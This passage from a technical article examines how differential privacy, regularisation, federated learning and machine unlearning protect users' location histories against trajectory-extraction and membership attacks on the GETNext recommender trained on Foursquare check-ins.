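GETNext keeps a vector of 128 numbers for user 417. One of the user's trajectories can push this vector by at most 10 in total length. The noise pushes it by about 85 in a random direction at every step, including the many steps whose batch contains none of the user's trajectories. The average user has 13 training trajectories, whose pushes add up to at most 130 in one pass, while the accumulated noise comes to about 1,800.

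A common journey is easier to learn despite the noise. If 2,000 trajectories all include the step from a station to the coffee shop next door, their updates to the shared weights point the same way and can outweigh the noise. DP-SGD is designed to keep patterns that many records support and lose those that only one supports. But much of what a location recommender offers depends on patterns found in only one record. Cai and colleagues give a similar explanation for the collapse in accuracy, and add that the model has to choose from more than 4,000 places.

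### One trajectory or everything about a user?

A differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one record. Cai and colleagues describe differential privacy as limiting the influence of a single data point, which in their setting most naturally means one trajectory, or one day of a user's life. That protects a single visit to a clinic but offers much less to someone who goes every Thursday, because removing one day leaves the other visits in the training data.

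If each trajectory has a guarantee of ε, then k trajectories together have a guarantee of only kε. For a user with 13 trajectories, which is about the average, an ε of 5 becomes 65, and the resulting limit of e⁶⁵, or about 10²⁸, is too loose to protect the user. To keep the average user's total at 5 with per-trajectory guarantees, the company would need an ε of about 0.4 per trajectory, which requires roughly thirteen times as much noise.

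User-level privacy avoids this by treating a person's whole history as one record. In *Differentially Private Learning of Markov Chains* (October 2026), Gupta, Guzmán and Ullah worked out how much more data it takes. A Markov chain is a table of the probabilities of moving from each place to each other place. They estimate the table from N users, who each contribute T steps, so that every row is within an error of α. Their item-level guarantee protects one step in one user's trajectory, which is narrower than a whole day, and their user-level guarantee protects the entire trajectory.

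With S places and π for the long-run share of time spent in the rarest one, the number of users needed has these main parts, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

- ordinary sampling, with no privacy: S / (πTα²)
- extra for item-level privacy: S / (επTα)
- extra for user-level privacy: S^1.5 / (αε√(πT))

With 100 equally popular places, 1,000 steps per user (T), an error of 0.1 and an ε of 1, sampling alone requires about 1,000 users. Item-level privacy adds 100, while user-level privacy adds about 3,200. These figures omit constants, so only their proportions mean much. Even so, protecting a single step can add little to the number of users needed for sampling, unlike protecting all of a person's steps. When places are equally popular, the user-level term is √T times the item-level one, which is still far better than the factor of T that the general rule for groups of records would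 suggest.

The result doesn't transfer directly to Foursquare. The user-level formula holds only when every trajectory is long enough to visit every place repeatedly, and a user with 60 check-ins can't visit all 4,556 places even once. Gupta and colleagues also assume that everyone follows the same table of probabilities, so their users have no personal habits for a model to learn.

User-level privacy limits how much a model can learn about one person's habits. Without user 417's history, that user's vector in GETNext would remain untrained. A strict user-level guarantee requires the finished model to be much the same with or without that history, so the vector can't hold much useful information. A recommender could still personalise by reading the user's recent history with each query, as many shopping recommenders do, or by keeping the personal part of the model on the user's phone. In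 both cases the shared model could have a user-level guarantee, but the personal part would need separate protection.

### Why did regularisation fail on planted secrets?

Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, found that simple defences did not prevent extraction. They tested three kinds of regularisation on a language model with a planted random number, and their search could still extract the number every time.

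- Weight decay had nothing to correct in the original model, which wasn't overfitting. On a smaller sample of text, where the model did overfit, it improved the loss on unseen text but had no effect on the number's exposure, the measure of memorisation based on its rank among alternatives.
- Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made no statistically significant difference. The researchers trained ten models at each of several rates, up to 90%.
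- Quantisation, which stored each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, left the number as the model's most likely candidate.

Stopping at the lowest loss on unseen text hadn't helped either. DP-SGD did. The table shows models trained for 100 passes with one planted nine-digit number, for which the maximum exposure is about 30 bits. (The researchers estimated the exposures, so one is slightly higher.)

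| ε | Loss on unseen text | Increase in loss | Exposure | Extraction possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DP | 1.17 | – | 31.0 | Yes |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.26 | 8% | 2.8 | No |
| 89 | 1.34 | 15% | 2.1 | No |
| 5.26 | 1.41 | 21% | 1.8 | No |
| 0.65 | 1.69 | 44% | 1.1 | No |

Training also took 10 to 100 times as long. But at an ε of about 5, the language model's drop in quality was mild compared with GETNext's collapse. The percentages aren't comparable, because one measures loss and the other top-10 accuracy, but the amount of training data per possible output helps explain the gap. The language model predicted one of a few dozen characters and was trained on 5 MB of text. GETNext predicted one of 4,556 places and was trained on about 51,000 check-ins, or about 11 per place.

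Weight decay and early stopping protected trajectories but not a planted number, possibly because the two kinds of secret are different. Kouam and colleagues describe planted secrets as outliers and real trajectories, which the model has to learn from, as inliers.

Only one number follows the words "The random number is" in the text, so no other example trains the model to predict a different answer. User 417, however, goes from the coffee shop to the office on most days and to the gym on some, and other people go from there to other places. When weight decay reduces how much the model memorizes individual details, the model can rank these alternatives above the real sequence.

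But regularisation is meant to preserve general patterns, so it should make an unusual trip harder to retain while leaving a routine commute easy to recover. If TrajExtract had mostly been recovering routine commutes, weight decay should have done little to stop it.

The experiments also differed in ways that may matter more. TrajExtract kept improving after GETNext began to overfit, and stopping training after five passes prevents that improvement. The language model's memorization of the number didn't come from overfitting, so preventing overfitting had less effect on it.

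The attack on trajectories also had less margin than the attack on the planted number. If a defence reduced the trajectory attack's average success per step from 43% to 30%, its success rate over three steps would fall from 7.7% to 2.7%, a drop of almost two-thirds. The planted number was about 15 times as likely as the next most likely candidate, so a similar loss of confidence would still have left it ranked first.

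This suggests that weight decay and early stopping weaken the traces of a trajectory without erasing them. The same defences didn't stop the membership attacks, which supports this interpretation. A user whose data resemble a planted secret, such as someone who always goes from one obscure place to another that nobody else visits, might still be exposed even though fewer sequences are recovered overall. Researchers could test this by planting random trajectories in the Foursquare data and running TrajExtract under each defence.

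The top rows of the table suggest testing GETNext with much weaker noise. An ε of one billion gives no meaningful guarantee, yet clipping with a tiny amount of noise was enough to stop extraction. Cai and colleagues report plain DP-SGD only at ε = 5, where the noise had already ruined the model. Training with much weaker noise might keep most of GETNext's accuracy. It would probably protect unusual visits better than routines, since surprising examples produce the largest gradients and clipping reduces those the most. A daily commute produces many small gradients below the threshold, which clipping leaves unchanged.

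### Adding noise only where it is needed

In their 2026 audit, Kouam and colleagues propose, but don't test, applying noise or dropout more heavily to the users whose data a model memorises most easily. This could spare most users the loss of accuracy, but the dropout results above are a reason for caution. Choosing the users is also difficult, because people with regular habits are more exposed to extraction, while people with unusual data are more exposed to membership inference. The choice also depends on private data, so a formal guarantee would have to account for that choice.

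*Meta-Learning and Targeted Differential Privacy* (Müllner and Schedl, April 2026) applies differential privacy only to the most stereotypical parts of users' data, which are most likely to reveal a person's gender or age. This led to a lower measured privacy risk than applying it uniformly. The paper also uses meta-learning to make the model more robust to the remaining noise. These results are for sensitive attributes and may not carry over to whole sequences, because data typical of a gender may overlap little with data that reveal where someone went on a given day.

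### Private training since 2025

Recent studies report mixed results on how much privacy protection harms recommenders, and they mostly measure recommendation quality. *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* (2025) evaluates several differential privacy techniques and identifies ranges of ε that balance privacy, accuracy and bias acceptably. It advises companies to test several settings for themselves. The techniques protect single interactions, such as one rating or click, and the study leaves user-level privacy to future work.

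*Privacy Preserving Recommender Systems Balancing Personalization with Privacy* (2026) compares ordinary training with DP-SGD on models including GRU4Rec, a recurrent sequence recommender. It uses synthetic clicks, so the results are a weak guide to how much accuracy a service would lose on real histories.

Other researchers keep the data on users' devices. Soni, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Predict Your Next Move Without Breaking Your Privacy?*, use federated learning. Each device trains on its own data and shares updates to a common model instead of the records. Their system's first prediction was right 12.55% of the time on Gowalla data and 8.71% on Foursquare data, which they describe as state of the art. These figures aren't comparable with GETNext's 16% and 34%, which come from New York check-ins only. Federated learning leaves no central database for an insider to read,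 but it doesn't by itself stop a beam search, because the common model can still memorise what it learned from each device. To stop the search, the system would also need to clip the updates and add noise to them.

### Can a company remove a user's history afterwards?

Machine unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. The most reliable method is to delete the data and retrain from scratch, which takes a lot of compute if deletion requests arrive every day.

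One way to reduce retraining is to split the data into parts, called shards, and train a separate model on each. After a deletion request, the company retrains only the models whose shards contained the deleted data. Betello, Purificato and colleagues (2026) argue in *SURF* that this works poorly for recommenders because a popular item appears in many shards. Their objection is weaker when the company is deleting one user's data, since it could keep each user's history in a single shard. But each model would then learn from fewer users, which could make its recommendations worse.

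SURF itself, presented in November 2026, removes the influence of an item from a sequence recommender without retraining it:

1. Find the items whose learned vectors are closest to that of the item to forget.
2. Collect the user histories that contain any of these items.
3. Train a small auxiliary model on those histories.
4. At each query, subtract the auxiliary model's scores, multiplied by a constant, from the original model's scores.

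Betello and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets, including Foursquare check-ins. They report that it was about as effective as full retraining but took 2% of the time, and that its recommendation quality was up to 32% better than that of existing unlearning methods.

SURF has two serious limits against this attack. It removes an item's influence for everyone, so it could suppress a clinic across the whole service but isn't designed to remove user 417's history. It also leaves the original model unchanged. The researchers present this as an advantage because the company can reverse the process, but an insider with the model file can also reverse it by skipping the subtraction. The mathematical argument that the influence disappears also depends on the auxiliary model's scores closely matching the forgotten item's contribution, which is hard to achieve because a model trained on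 whole histories will learn much else.

Two studies from August 2025 address forgetting less than a person's full history. *Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes preliminary experiments in which sequence recommenders for online shops received many small requests to forget interactions with sensitive items, which is closer to what a user might want after buying something embarrassing. Unlearning succeeded within several seconds, and a modified algorithm designed for recommenders worked better than general ones. *Curriculum Approximate Unlearning for Session-based Recommendation* (2025) addresses models trained on sessions, which are short sequences of clicks.

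To test whether unlearning stops extraction, a company could run the same beam search on the unlearned model and on one retrained without the user's data. A sequence that only the unlearned model returns is a sign that it retains some of that data.

A company can use SURF or retraining only before it deletes its user records. SURF needs user histories to train its auxiliary model, and retraining needs the data of everyone who stays. In the insider scenario, the company has already deleted its records and kept only the model, so the safest course is to delete the model too.
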